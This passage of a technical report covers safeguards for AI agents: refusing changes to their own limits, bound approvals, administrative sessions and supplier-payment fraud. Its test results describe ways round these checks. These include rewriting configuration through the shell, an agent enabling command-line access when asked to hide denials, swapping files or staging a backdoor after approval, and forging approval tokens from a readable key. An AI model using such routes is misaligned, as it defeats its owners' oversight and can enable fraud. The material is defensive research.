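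Hossain and Mahmud then looked for ways around the floor. They sent 17 hand-written changes directly to the tool, some with the protected setting misspelled, capitalized or nested inside a larger block. The tool refused nine and saved the other eight, none of which widened a limit. They also wrote 17 adversarial requests, including some where the user rejected the refusal and demanded the same result through other settings. With no defense, the model saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases. With the two versions of the floor, it tried to save one in 33 of 98 cases and never succeeded.

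The floor covers only writes through `config_set`, so an agent with a command line can rewrite the file directly.

The rates are approximate. Repeated passes of one request resemble each other, so 36 cases carry about as much information as six independent ones. The models ran without extended reasoning, and a fault in Dispach put messages in the wrong order after each case's first model call, which could have changed some counts. The contrast between the two prompts is more reliable, because each blocked one type of request completely and left the other about as frequent as before.

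### Hard cases

Dispach also refuses most changes that tighten a limit, because its tool can't always tell a narrower value from a wider one. A new list of forbidden commands may add one command and drop another that somebody else put there. A shorter list of writable folders may include a parent folder that contains all the old ones and more. The tool can judge the direction of a change only where the values have a fixed order. This is why the agent may set `onMutate` to `confirm`, which keeps a check in place.

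Tightening a setting can also cause harm. An attacker who persuades the agent to remove its owner from the list of permitted senders locks the owner out. A sensible exception would cover settings where the values have a clear order and the owner can easily reverse a mistake.

The case for letting the agent act is stronger when a key has leaked, because the thief can use the key until someone disables it. Disabling a key gives nobody new access, but issuing a replacement creates a new working credential. A designer could therefore give the agent an operation that disables a named key, accepts no new value and alerts the owner. A fraudster might misuse this operation to interrupt a service, but the owner can reverse that, unlike a theft.

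Dispach's layout also makes replacing a token simpler. Its protected setting holds only the name of the variable that contains the token. The owner can put a new token in the variable without changing the setting, and the agent never has to handle the token.

The rule is most annoying for an owner who wants the change. The owner in the wifi request had a reasonable aim and had given the agent permission to change its settings. The floor still blocks the change, because the tool would receive the same call if a stranger's message had prompted it. The owner can edit the file directly, outside the conversation. For this to work, the refusal message has to include the reason, because an owner who hears only that the change failed may try to switch the protection off. In one run with the floor, Haiku told the user that the system "treats binding to a reachable address as your decision".

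Some capabilities let the agent undo the limits on configuration changes. Dispach lets the agent enable the command line because it treats this as a capability change. When an adversarial request asked the agent to stop telling the user that actions were denied, the agent enabled access to the command line in all five valid passes and could then have rewritten every protected setting. The list of refused changes should therefore include enabling any tool that can write to the configuration file, unless a sandbox protects the file. Commey's system provides such protection by applying the broker's file rules to every program the agent starts.

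Designers also disagree about scheduled jobs. Dispach lets the agent create them as an ordinary capability. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* treats its scheduling tool as sensitive, because the jobs keep running after the task ends, and advises denying the tool to any agent that handles untrusted content. OpenClaw's choice is safer by the test of whether a change outlasts the task. A daily job that summarizes the inbox is harmless, but a fraudster could use the same tool to make the agent follow a malicious instruction every morning.

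By October 2026, Hossain and Mahmud had extended their floor to nine categories. The additions include the model endpoint, limits on what the agent may read, the owner's connected accounts and which add-on skills may run code. Their study covers only the agent's own settings, but the same reasoning applies to a supplier's bank details, which are kept in the company's records.

### What current agents protect

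Claude Code's auto mode has hard denials, which are blocks that neither a user's request nor an exception in the settings can lift. According to Anthropic, sending code or secrets to an outside address is blocked this way. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Companies can add their own hard denials, written in ordinary language. An accounts office might forbid any change to a supplier's bank details. This would be stricter than the default for many destinations. For example, auto mode blocks a change to where a project's code is sent, but the user can clear the block by naming the new destination.

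Nothing the user says can override a hard denial, but the reviewer model can fail to recognize that a call falls under the rule. A containment floor needs no interpretation because it compares the setting's name with a list. A block that must not depend on the reviewer still needs a fixed deny rule.

Claude Code also restricts who can change the reviewer's rules. According to Anthropic, the reviewer ignores auto-mode rules in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include rules that permit its own attacks. Developers can add personal rules but cannot remove the company's. Their exceptions can override the company's ordinary blocks, but not hard denials.

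Coding agents also protect particular files. Claude Code's list covers its own settings folder, Git's internal folder, editor settings, the scripts that run when a command line opens, package managers' settings and the list of connected tool servers. Editing many of these files is dangerous because other programs later run or trust their contents. A general rule that allows edits does not apply to the protected files. According to Anthropic, by November the list also included the stored copy of the company's policy and any settings file the user had supplied at startup.

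Whether Claude Code's own settings have any protection from the agent depends on the mode the user chooses. As Anthropic described the modes in September, when the agent tries to write to those settings, Claude Code asks the user in manual mode and sends the write to the reviewer in auto mode. It refuses the write in a mode for unattended runs with only pre-approved tools, and allows it in the mode that skips permission checks. An administrator can turn on a setting that makes the file-editing tools refuse to write to settings files in every mode, but shell commands would still need to be sandboxed.

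OpenAI's Codex enforces this protection through the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`, which holds Codex's own configuration, read-only even inside a project that the agent may edit. The restriction covers commands that the agent runs, the route that Hossain and Mahmud's floor leaves open. However, `.agents` and `.codex` are protected only if they already exist. The agent can also ask to run a command outside the sandbox, and then the user or the reviewer model decides. The reviewer model's policy tells it to look for lasting damage to security, but only critical-risk actions are always refused, so the user or reviewer model can still approve some changes that the sandbox would block.

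Code editors mostly ask the user to confirm critical configuration changes rather than refusing them. In September 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its Copilot agent would request confirmation before editing certain sensitive files in VS Code. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that commands or other tools may still change these files, and that modes with automatic approval can bypass the confirmation. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes similar defaults for a coding agent, which needs explicit approval to edit Git's folder, editor settings, password files and files that control how a project is built. Users can add their own patterns, and the last matching pattern wins. A broad permission at the end of the list would therefore cancel the protection above it, which cannot happen in a system that checks deny rules first.

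PegasusAI Studio also asks instead of refusing. It is a website where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three levels of autonomy:

- Under "assist", the agent can answer and make suggestions, but the user has to carry out any change.
- Under "approve", the default, it edits files in the user's project and data folders freely but needs confirmation for changes elsewhere.
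- Under "autopilot", it never asks for confirmation.

By default, a write anywhere else in the home directory always prompts the user because, as Thareja and colleagues explain, a change to a command-line startup file or to the agent's own configuration could alter the agent's permissions. Submitting a computation also always needs confirmation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. Thareja and colleagues have not moved any type of action to autopilot.

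Asking the user to approve a configuration change is easier to defend here than in the accounts office. Each user logs in through a university or similar institution and works in a separate environment, and the agent has no privileges that the user lacks. Whoever answers the prompt is therefore known and has authority over the files. But the agent also reads outside material, and a user who approves a misleading change gives the agent wider permissions in later sessions. The published case studies show agents repairing and rerunning failed computations with the user's approval, but none tested whether a user would notice a harmful change to the agent's settings.

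OpenClaw now goes further than its list of permitted settings by giving the agent's gateway tool no operation for writing settings. The tool can read the configuration and start updates that the owner requests. For other lasting changes, the agent sends a request to a separate tool, which converts it into one of a set of defined operations. In a restricted run, a person must approve the operation. At the Full Access permission level, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without a prompt, so the agent can still change lasting settings during an ordinary session.

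## Making a legitimate critical change outside the session

Sometimes the email about new bank details is genuine. If Brandt Paper has closed its old account, someone has to update the supplier register before the company can pay Brandt's invoices. A company that provides no way to do this outside the session will soon face demands to switch the refusal off.

Editing the configuration file by hand, as owners do in Hossain and Mahmud's system, is enough for one person with one machine if the agent has no command line. An accounts office needs something more formal, an administrative session. This is a separately authenticated setting, outside the agent's reach, in which people make critical changes. The full procedure has five steps:

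1. The agent may draft a change request, which has no effect by itself.
2. A person opens an administrative session and logs in afresh.
3. That person confirms the new value through a channel that did not supply it.
4. If a wrong value could cost a lot, a second person also has to approve, or the change waits for a set period.
5. The system logs the change and notifies the old destination.

### How common the fraud is among people

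Criminals redirected payments this way long before AI agents existed. In business email compromise, they break into or imitate an email account the victim trusts and use it to get money sent to themselves. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024. The average loss was about $123,000, and only investment fraud cost victims more in total. Bank transfers made up 86% of the reported transactions.

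These figures cover only what victims reported. They include one-off payments, such as house deposits, as well as changed supplier records. They measure how much the fraud costs when people are the targets, not how often an agent would be deceived.

Victims recover some of the money if they act quickly. In 3,900 frauds of various kinds, the FBI asked banks to freeze the funds, and the banks froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. The rate across all frauds is probably much lower, because many victims report too late.

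A case in Baltimore shows how people let such a change through. In December 2024, a fraudster posing as a city contractor submitted a false supplier contact form. One employee approved it despite incorrect details, according to Security Affairs' *Fraudster stole over $1.5 million from city of Baltimore*. In January the fraudster sent a fake voided check to support a change of bank account, and two more employees approved the change without verifying the documents. The fraudster diverted $1.52 million, of which the city recovered $721,236, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*.

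A city official told The Baltimore Banner that the employees had broken no city policy and that the fraudster had submitted all the required paperwork. If so, the policy was weak, because a fraudster can forge paperwork. The receiving bank flagged the payment because the account holder's name did not match the contractor's.

### Opening the administrative session

The agent's draft can save the finance manager some typing. It should give the supplier's record number, the current and proposed account numbers, and the message that prompted the request. It should not include a link to the administrative session or a phone number for the supplier, because the fraudster could have provided either. The manager opens the session from a saved address, on a device or in a browser that the agent does not operate.

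Fresh authentication means proving one's identity again while already logged in. The code-hosting site GitHub has required this since 2013 for what it then called dangerous actions. GitHub (2013) borrowed the idea from `sudo`, a Unix command that runs a single command with higher privileges. The current list, in GitHub's *Sudo mode*, resembles the critical changes in this design. It includes creating access tokens, adding login keys, changing an email address, and creating or viewing webhooks.

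After the user authenticates, GitHub allows further sensitive actions for two hours without asking again, and each action restarts the two-hour period. This spares people repeated prompts, but an agent working in the same browser could take sensitive actions during that time. Some users can also authenticate with a code that GitHub sends by email, which an agent with access to the mailbox could read. An agent's user is safer authenticating again for each change, with a passkey or security key on a separate device.

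*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a stricter form of separation. One control allows access to filtering rules, access lists and key-management data only while the system is not doing its normal work, for example during maintenance. For an agent, this would mean pausing it while someone edits its limits.

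David Clark and David Wilson described the general structure in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security. In their model, users can change protected data only through certified programs, and whoever certifies a program may not also run it. The system authenticates each user, keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and logs enough to reconstruct every change. Data from outside, such as an account number in an email, can enter only through a certified program that accepts or rejects it.

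In the accounts office, the supplier register is the protected data, and the form in the administrative session is the only program that can change bank details. The list allows the finance manager, but not the agent, to use that form. This arrangement controls who can make the change and how, but the form can check only that an account number is well formed, not whose account it is.

### Confirming the new value

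To find out, the manager calls Brandt Paper on a phone number that was on file before the request arrived and asks the supplier to read out the new account number. A busy person who is only asked whether the account number in the request is correct may just say yes. Comparing the two account numbers also catches a digit the agent swapped while drafting the request.

Several other checks look similar but prove little. Replying to the email or calling a number printed in it may only reach the fraudster. An incoming call from someone who sounds like the supplier's bookkeeper is also weak evidence, because software can imitate voices.

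A small test payment proves only that the bank account exists. NIST's digital identity guidelines require a comparable test when a user adds a recovery address: the login provider must verify the address by sending it a code. Entering the code shows that whoever made the request controls the address, which is useful when the user has already logged in. But a fraudster who emails new bank details also controls that bank account, so a test payment would not expose the fraud.

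The call is only as reliable as the stored phone number. In Baltimore, the fraudster got false contact details approved the month before sending the fake check. An employee who then called the number on file might have reached the fraudster. Contact details therefore need the same protection as account numbers, and if someone has changed them recently, the manager should use an older contact.

An independent check can also work after a payment has been sent. In April 2025, a city office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account, according to the FBI. Luckily for the city, another victim had reported the account the month before, and the receiving bank had already frozen it. The receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions, which turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

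### Adding a second person

NIST describes dual authorization as a rule that two people must approve and implement certain changes, which each organization selects for itself. Both people must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also recommends separating duties so that, for example, the people who administer access do not also administer the audit records.

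A small office can meet this requirement without permanent roles. A clerk may prepare one change and approve another, as long as nobody approves their own.

Dual authorization mainly protects against a dishonest employee and is less effective against a forged document. In Baltimore, two people approved the change of account, but neither verified the documents. The second approver in the accounts office should therefore check something the first did not, for instance by making the call or contacting a different person at the supplier.

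The threshold for a second approver should apply to the total of all payments at risk, not just the next invoice. One €4,200 payment to Brandt Paper is below the office's €10,000 limit for asking a manager, but three would exceed it.

### Logging the change and warning the old destination

For configuration changes, NIST's catalog describes an automated system that documents each proposed change, alerts the approvers, blocks the change until they approve it, and notifies designated staff when it is complete. The log should also record who confirmed the value and which phone number they called, so an investigator can check whether the call took place.

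A notice has to reach someone who would object to a fraudulent change. If the system notifies only the new email address, the notice may reach only the fraudster. Ory's *Notify previous addresses*, the documentation for an identity product, describes a feature that by default notifies any addresses removed by a change. NIST's identity guidelines require providers to support at least two notification addresses per account and to explain in each notice what to do if the recipient did not authorize the event. When someone adds a new login method, the notice must be sent through a channel independent of that transaction.

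The accounts office can't send a warning to a bank account, so it would write to every contact it already had on file for Brandt Paper when the request arrived. It should write before the new account number takes effect, while an objection can still prevent a loss.

### The forged email, step by step

Suppose the email to the accounts office is forged, and the agent has copied the fraudster's account number into a change request. The table shows the effect of each measure by itself.

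| Measure | What happens | Does it stop the fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted request | The fraudster's number waits for a person | No |
| Fresh authentication | The real finance manager logs in and sees the false number | No |
| Call to the number in the email | The fraudster confirms the change | No |
| Call to the number already on file | Brandt Paper says it has not changed banks | Yes, if the number on file is genuine |
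| Second approver who reads the same email | The approver sees the same false evidence | Usually not |
| Delay without a notice | The false number takes effect later | Usually not |
| Delay with a notice to the old contacts | Brandt Paper can object in time | Yes, if someone reads the notice |
| Log | An investigator can trace the change afterwards | No |

Fresh authentication is still necessary to stop a different attack, in which an agent under the fraudster's control submits the form itself and nobody makes the call.

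The same procedure can fail if the fraudster has an accomplice at Brandt Paper who answers the telephone. A hacked mailbox at the supplier is less of a problem, because the telephone call still exposes the fraud even if the email comes from the genuine address and quotes real invoices. The notice sent to that mailbox might not expose it, because the fraudster could delete the notice, which is a reason to notify more than one contact.

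If Brandt Paper really has changed banks, the manager has to log in and make a telephone call to update the details. During any delay, the office can hold payments to the supplier or arrange with the supplier how to handle urgent invoices.

### Businesses with no second person

A sole trader can log in again and call the supplier, but has no second approver. A delay can partly replace one. Phones also usually have a single owner, and Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a delay meant to protect against a thief who has the phone and knows its passcode. When the phone is away from familiar places, changing the account password requires a face or fingerprint check, an hour's wait and another check. The owner can use that hour to mark the phone as lost.

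Apple also blocks the obvious ways around the delay. A user who is away from familiar places must also wait to turn the protection off, and a user with the protection on cannot change these settings on Apple's website. A company could likewise apply its delay to any change that would shorten the delay.

Two parts of Apple's design suit an agent less well. By default, the phone skips the extra checks at home and at work, but an agent usually runs on its owner's own computer, so a familiar location does not make a request safer. Apple's "Always" setting, which applies the checks everywhere, is a better model. The one-hour wait relies on the owner noticing that the phone is missing. A supplier cannot see a changed record in someone else's register, so a trader's delay must begin with a notice and last long enough for someone to read it, perhaps two working days.

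Delays also inconvenience legitimate users. According to the *Mobile* page of the University System of New Hampshire's help desk, people must wait an hour before common troubleshooting steps such as signing out of an account, which slows repairs. Supplier changes are rarer and seldom urgent, so delaying them matters less.

Someone outside the business can help approve a critical change. NIST's identity guidelines let an account holder name trusted associates who can receive recovery codes. Similarly, a trader could arrange for an accountant or relative to receive a code for each critical change and release it only after hearing the reason. This helps only if the associate questions the requests instead of forwarding every code.

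### Replacing keys on a schedule

Companies often replace credentials regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. An office with hundreds of keys can't open an administrative session for every replacement, and an agent should not handle new keys. A short program with no language model can do the job:

1. It asks the service for a new key with the same permissions as the old one.
2. It stores the new key in the credential vault.
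3. It makes a test call with the new key.
4. If the call works, it disables the old key. If not, it keeps the old key and alerts a person.

NIST recommends the same order for people's login methods, with the provider invalidating the old one only after the replacement has been used successfully. The program is safe to run unattended because it makes no choices that an attacker could influence. A person sets the service, the permissions and the vault entry in advance, and changing any of them requires an administrative session. The agent must also be unable to edit the program, because it could otherwise send every new key elsewhere.

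After a leak, the first step is to disable the old key. According to NIST's guidelines, leaving a compromised credential active usually does more harm than mistakenly disabling one that is still secure.

### Emergencies

Sometimes an organization can't wait for a second approver. NIST tells organizations setting up dual authorization to consider the risk of waiting when public safety or the environment requires an immediate response. Its catalog also includes an audited override for situations such as a threat to life or to an organization's most important work. Engineers call this break-glass access. The organization decides in advance when the override can be used and who can use it, and the system records each use.

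The emergency credential for changing an agent's limits should be stored where the agent cannot read it, such as on a security key in a safe. Using the credential should immediately alert someone who is not involved in the change, and a manager should review every change afterwards.

Fraudsters also claim urgency, for example by emailing that deliveries will stop unless the company pays the new account today. That is not the kind of emergency NIST means. The override can reasonably drop the second approver or the delay, but it should keep the call to the supplier, which takes a few minutes and is the step most likely to expose the fraud.

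Actions that only stop something need less protection. A clerk who suspects a fraudulent change should be able to freeze payments to that supplier at once, without using the override. If money has already been sent, the FBI advises contacting the bank immediately to request a recall and then filing a complaint, whatever the amount.

### Keeping ordinary work out of the administrative session

People who are refused several times a day may start working in the administrative session all the time. If they read email there or connect the agent to it, they lose the protection, because hostile text can again reach a session that can change critical settings. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. On GitHub, for example, each sensitive action renews a two-hour authentication window, so someone who performs one every hour never has to authenticate again that day.

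NIST's catalog addresses this habit by requiring people with access to security functions to use a less privileged account or role for everything else. The company can enforce this by limiting the administrative session to forms for the protected settings, with no agent, mailbox or general web browser, and closing it after each change.

The log can also show that the list of refused changes was badly chosen. If staff open the session every week to add another ordinary website to the agent's permitted destinations, an administrator could approve a set of suitable sites in advance and let users choose from it. The administrator should not do the same for bank details just because calling the supplier is tedious.

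## Tying an approval to the exact operation

In the accounts office, a finance manager has to approve any payment above €10,000. Suppose the assistant proposes to pay Brandt Paper €14,000, the manager approves at ten o'clock, and the broker sends the money at eleven. The approval protects the office only if the broker sends the payment that the manager reviewed. A bound approval is valid only for the exact operation, target, arguments and period that the reviewer saw.

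### What can change after the approval

The table lists five things that can change during that hour and what the approval record must contain for the broker to detect each change.

| What changes | Example | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments | The agent submits the approved call with €41,000 | The operation and its arguments, or a digest of them |
| The object behind a name | "Brandt" now leads to another supplier's record | The number of the record the broker found |
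| The state of the target | A clerk has already paid the invoice by hand | The facts the decision relied on, such as an open invoice |
| The policy | The company has suspended payments to Brandt Paper | The version of the policy in force |
| The number of runs | The agent submits the approved call twice | A number that works only once |

A digest is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. The approval record can therefore store a digest instead of a long message. The record also needs the requester's identity, so that no other agent can use the approval, and an expiry time, because an unnoticed change becomes more likely as time passes. Just before execution, the broker has to look up the target again and compare everything with the record.

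Designers can easily forget to tie an approval to the agent that requested it. The approval token in *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) at first covered only the approver, the tool, the arguments, the permitted scope and the expiry time. A helper agent could have used an approval meant for the main agent, so Wang added the identities of the agent and the session.

Wang then tested how Claude Code handles this. The settings allowed one script, and the main agent had to delegate running it to a helper that had no permission of its own. The helper ran the script in 18 of 19 runs. When Wang checked the recorded calls against the new token, it blocked all 18. Wang chose the rule that an approval belongs to one agent, so whether the original behavior is a fault depends on what the user meant. The token also blocked the helper in three live runs, and the agents did not finish the task in any of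 them. A company that binds approvals to one agent therefore needs a way to approve delegated work.

The agent must also not be able to create or alter approvals. Wang's prototype kept its secret key in a file the agent could read, so the agent could have used the key to produce valid tokens for itself.

### Earlier forms in payments and signatures

European payment law has required a limited form of bound approval since September 2019, which Article 5 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 calls dynamic linking. When a customer pays online, the bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees.

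Dynamic linking protects against malicious software that changes a transfer after the customer has entered it. The code in the accounts office would also stop working if the agent changed €14,000 to €41,000. The regulation does not require the code to depend on the state of an invoice or the company's policy, so an agent's broker has to check those too.

Digital signatures raised a related problem earlier. A person reads a document on a screen but signs the data sent to the signing device, and a compromised computer can show one document and send another. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the goal in the title of a 1998 article, *WYSIWYS? What You See Is What You Sign?* The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures required that secure signing devices neither alter the data nor prevent the signer from seeing it before signing.

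The broker should build the approval screen from the same resolved data it will later use to execute the operation. If the agent writes the description on that screen, a manager may approve one payment while the approval record covers another.

### The Sovereign Execution Broker

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) applies these requirements to agents that manage cloud systems. In its main example, an agent asks to open port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic, on a company firewall to an internal range of addresses.

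He and Yu's *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a separate admission service that reviews the proposal and issues a signed certificate. The certificate contains the operation, target and parameters, the evidence behind the decision, a validity period, the policy version, a revocation number and a single-use number. If a person has to approve, that person signs the proposal together with a digest of the evidence, so the signature can't be reused for another proposal or for the same proposal in changed circumstances.

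When the agent asks to carry out the change, the broker makes eight checks:

1. **Signature.** The admission service must have signed the certificate, and nobody may have altered it since.
2. **Match.** The request must have the same operation, firewall, port and address range as the certificate, along with its identifier and single-use number. A request to open port 22, which is used for remote login, would fail.
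3. **Time.** The request must arrive within the validity period.
4. **Policy version.** The certificate must name the policy now in force. If the company has changed its firewall policy, the agent has to apply again.
5. **Revocation.** Each certificate contains the value of a shared counter at the time of issue. Raising the counter in an emergency cancels every outstanding certificate.
6. **Drift.** The broker queries the live system and compares it with the evidence in the certificate. If someone has since shut down that part of the network, the broker refuses.
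7. **Replay.** The single-use number must be new. The broker reserves it in a database that rejects duplicates, so two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed.
8. **Enforceable scope.** Some component must be able to enforce every limit in the certificate. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can restrict a temporary credential to this operation on this firewall. If its permissions cannot express the port or address range, the broker's own proxy has to check them. If nothing can enforce a limit, the broker refuses.

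Only then does the broker obtain a short-lived credential and make the change.

The outcome of the drift check depends on which facts it compares and how much difference it allows. When set to allow no difference, the broker rejected a request if anything in the monitored state had changed, even a firewall's description, and refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. An accounts office would do better to compare only the supplier's account number and the invoice's status, so that a new postal address does not cancel a payment.

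### Why a crash uses up the approval

If the broker crashes after sending the €14,000 payment but before the bank replies, its records cannot show whether the bank paid. Reusing the approval could pay Brandt Paper twice, while treating it as used would at worst delay the payment until it gets a new approval.

He and Yu therefore treat a certificate as used once the target may have acted. The design allows an exception if the broker can prove it attempted no change. Such proof can come from a record written before the call, from the target itself, or from an identifier the broker sends with the operation so the target can recognize a repeat. The prototype is stricter in one respect, because if it crashes after reserving the single-use number, the certificate stays used even if the broker never contacted the target.

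A single-use number can't stop a duplicate that arrives as a new request. Majid (2026) describes such a case in *HGC*, a design that lets companies change agent providers without losing control of approvals and records. A manager approves an order, but the agent then changes the delivery address, so the company's system requires a new approval. The system sends the revised order, but the connection fails before a reply arrives. The company then switches to another provider, whose agent proposes the same purchase under a new identifier.

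In Majid's design, the company's system keeps a record that the first order's outcome is unknown and holds the second order. It then queries the purchasing system, finds the first order and drops the second. By default, the hold covers every action the system controls in that run, which can delay unrelated work. The company can narrow the hold if it knows which actions could conflict. Two unrelated runs could still place the same order. Majid has not yet built or measured the system.

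### Latency and fault tests

He and Yu measured how much time their checks add to changes in AWS and in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. They ran 5,000 trials on each. The table gives typical times in milliseconds.

| Step | Kubernetes change | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the signature and matching the request | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Reserving the single-use number | 3.20 | 3.20 |
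| Querying the live system for drift | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Obtaining a temporary credential | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Recording the result | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Total added | 28.20 | 136.90 |

A direct firewall change took 85 milliseconds, and the broker raises the total to an estimated 222. Nobody would notice the delay for a payment or a firewall change, but He and Yu consider it too slow for systems that have to react within microseconds. The delay comes mainly from asking the cloud provider for the current state and for a credential, while checking the certificate takes almost no time. A company that wanted a faster broker would therefore be tempted to drop the drift check.

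For the security tests, He and Yu ran 1,000 cases in each of nine scenarios, including altered requests, reused certificates, outdated policies and a lost connection to the revocation service. The broker rejected every invalid request. They also simulated 50 crashes. In the 25 crashes before the target was called, no change took place. The other 25 came during or after the call, and the broker recovered the correct outcome each time without repeating a change.

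These results show that the checks work as written. He and Yu built each scenario around a condition the broker already tests, and they simulated the lost connections and crashes. The perfect score therefore does not predict how the broker would handle an attack they had not thought of.

The broker refreshes its copy of the counter every five seconds, and in the tests a revocation took 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most to stop all requests. A request could still pass in the first seconds of an emergency. The temporary AWS credentials last at least 15 minutes, so after a leak the company would depend on the limits attached to the credential and on the proxy.

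### The approval records of Zero-Trust Agent Cells

When a request needs approval in Commey's Zero-Trust Agent Cells, the broker creates a record showing the reviewer the reason for the review, the agent's stated purpose, and the operation with any links already followed.

After the reviewer approves, the agent submits the request again with the record's identifier. The broker resolves the request again and compares it with the record. The approval works once, within ten minutes, for the same agent, tool, arguments and object. For a new file, the record also shows that the file does not exist yet. For a commit, which saves a set of changes to a project's history, the record includes the latest commit, the current branch and the staged changes (those selected for saving).

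Commey added the checks on objects and state after finding two flaws. In one, the agent asked to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate. After the reviewer approved the request, a script redirected the link to the password file `.env`. The approval still matched because it covered only the arguments, and the file name in them had not changed.

In the other attack, the agent staged a spelling correction and asked to commit it. After the reviewer approved, the agent also staged a backdoor, and the commit included both. The text of the commit request did not change. When Commey later tested removing the binding to objects and state, both kinds of attack worked again.

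The mark showing that an approval has been used must also be protected from overwriting. A reviewer's program might read the list of approvals before the broker marks one as used. If the program then saves its old copy, that approval becomes valid again. Commey prevents this by locking the list during each update.

The binding is still incomplete for some git commands. The record for a merge, for example, does not include the state of the branch being merged, so a reviewer who approves the merge has no guarantee that the agent will merge the version they looked at.

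### When an exact command has other effects

An approval can match the exact command without covering everything the command does. In one of Wang's tests, the settings allowed only `git commit -m "wip"`. The project had a hook, a script that git runs automatically, and it added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included edits to a notes file that the command did not mention.

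Wang's token reduced this only to 8 of 20. The one run it blocked had a harmless second command added at the end, which broke the exact match. In the other eight runs, every field in the approval was correct. Wang planted the hook, so these figures do not show how often the problem occurs in real projects. Commey's system avoids this case by disabling git's hooks.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, looked for the same gap in 111 pairs of approval records and executions. They sorted effects into six classes, including starting a program, changing a file and using the network. In 40 pairs, the fields in the record left out at least one class of effect. Adding information about what such a command normally does reduced the number to 17, and adding information from the project's own files reduced it to 13.

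For example, `npm run build` runs whatever build script a project defines. One project's script may use only local files, while another's may download something. If the record of each call contains only the command, a policy that reads only those records can't allow the first call and refuse the second.

One remedy is to predict a command's effects and include them in the approval. In 17 test workflows, this reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. However, the policy requested another approval in 17 of 18 cases. A narrower rule, which requested one only when the prediction added an effect, did so in 7 of 18 cases. But it let through two of the seven cases in which the command alone had left out an effect.

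Binding an approval to an exact operation works better when the operation is narrow. A tool that sends one payment to one account has few effects to predict, but a command that runs a project's scripts can do almost anything, depending on what the scripts contain.

### Checking the log against what happened

A company can also check after a run whether the approved operations were the ones that took place. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a test for this, intended mainly for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. The test compares two lists:

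- *D* contains every change found by comparing a set of files or records before and after the run.
- *S* contains every irreversible operation that the log records as approved and successfully executed.

The run passes if *D* and *S* contain the same operation–target pairs, each the same number of times. It fails if something changed without an approval, the log contains a change that never happened, or an operation failed silently or reached the wrong target.

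Metere tested the criterion in 27,000 simulated runs. The criterion passed all 5,400 clean runs and flagged all 21,600 runs that contained a fault. But the faults were the four kinds that the criterion detects by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the program works.

Metere acknowledges that the criterion misses wrong content on the right target. If someone approves adding one line to a file and the agent adds a different line, the operation and target still match. In the accounts office, a payment of €41,000 to Brandt Paper would match an approval for €14,000. Adding a digest of the arguments to both lists would expose the difference, and a broker that checks the digest before executing the call can prevent the payment.

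The comparison also misses data theft that changes no records. If someone else makes a change during the run, it looks like the agent's work. Metere proposes running the test on a skill before a company trusts it, while a failure can damage only test files.

### What "approved" means in different products

Metere's log can record an approval even when no person was asked, because the company may let a fixed policy decide. Other systems use "approval" differently. Majid compared the public documentation of five products and designs.

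| Product or design | What a favorable decision covers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | One particular tool call |
| OpenAI's Codex | One command, or a category of commands for the session |
| Claude Code | Tool calls that match a configured rule |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | A tool call that a policy allows, given the caller and the request |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, proposed design | One exact action, with a digest, policy versions and an expiry time |

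Of these, only Microsoft's proposal resembles the full record described above. A session-wide approval in Codex can cover commands that nobody has reviewed, and an AgentCore decision involves no human consent. AgentCore also has a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, so a call that the policy would deny can still run.

These differences matter when a company changes products or combines them. If one product records only "approved", another may treat permission for a single order as permission for a whole session. Majid's design therefore records whether the decision came from a person, a fixed policy, an earlier general permission or an automated reviewer. It does not count an automated review as a person's approval.

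Majid compared the products' documentation and did not test the products. Microsoft's design is an accepted proposal, but the company may not have deployed it.

### What binding cannot guarantee

Binding ensures that the reviewed operation is the one that runs, but not that the reviewer understood it. If the finance manager approves a payment to the fraudster's account, every field will match and the broker will send the money there. Dynamic linking has the same limit, because a customer who believes the fraudster's account belongs to a supplier will confirm the payment when the amount is correct, even though the payee is wrong.

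He and Yu make the same point about their broker, which carries out a harmful change if the admission service has certified it. The service can also accept false evidence from a compromised source that it trusts. Majid notes that even a precise record cannot prevent a rushed approval or a misleading preview.

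## Getting a considered decision from the person who approves

A finance manager who gets many approval requests may click "Allow" without reading them. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People often reject a safe plan because they want something different, so the 39% is evidence that they read plans, but weaker evidence that they catch harmful ones.

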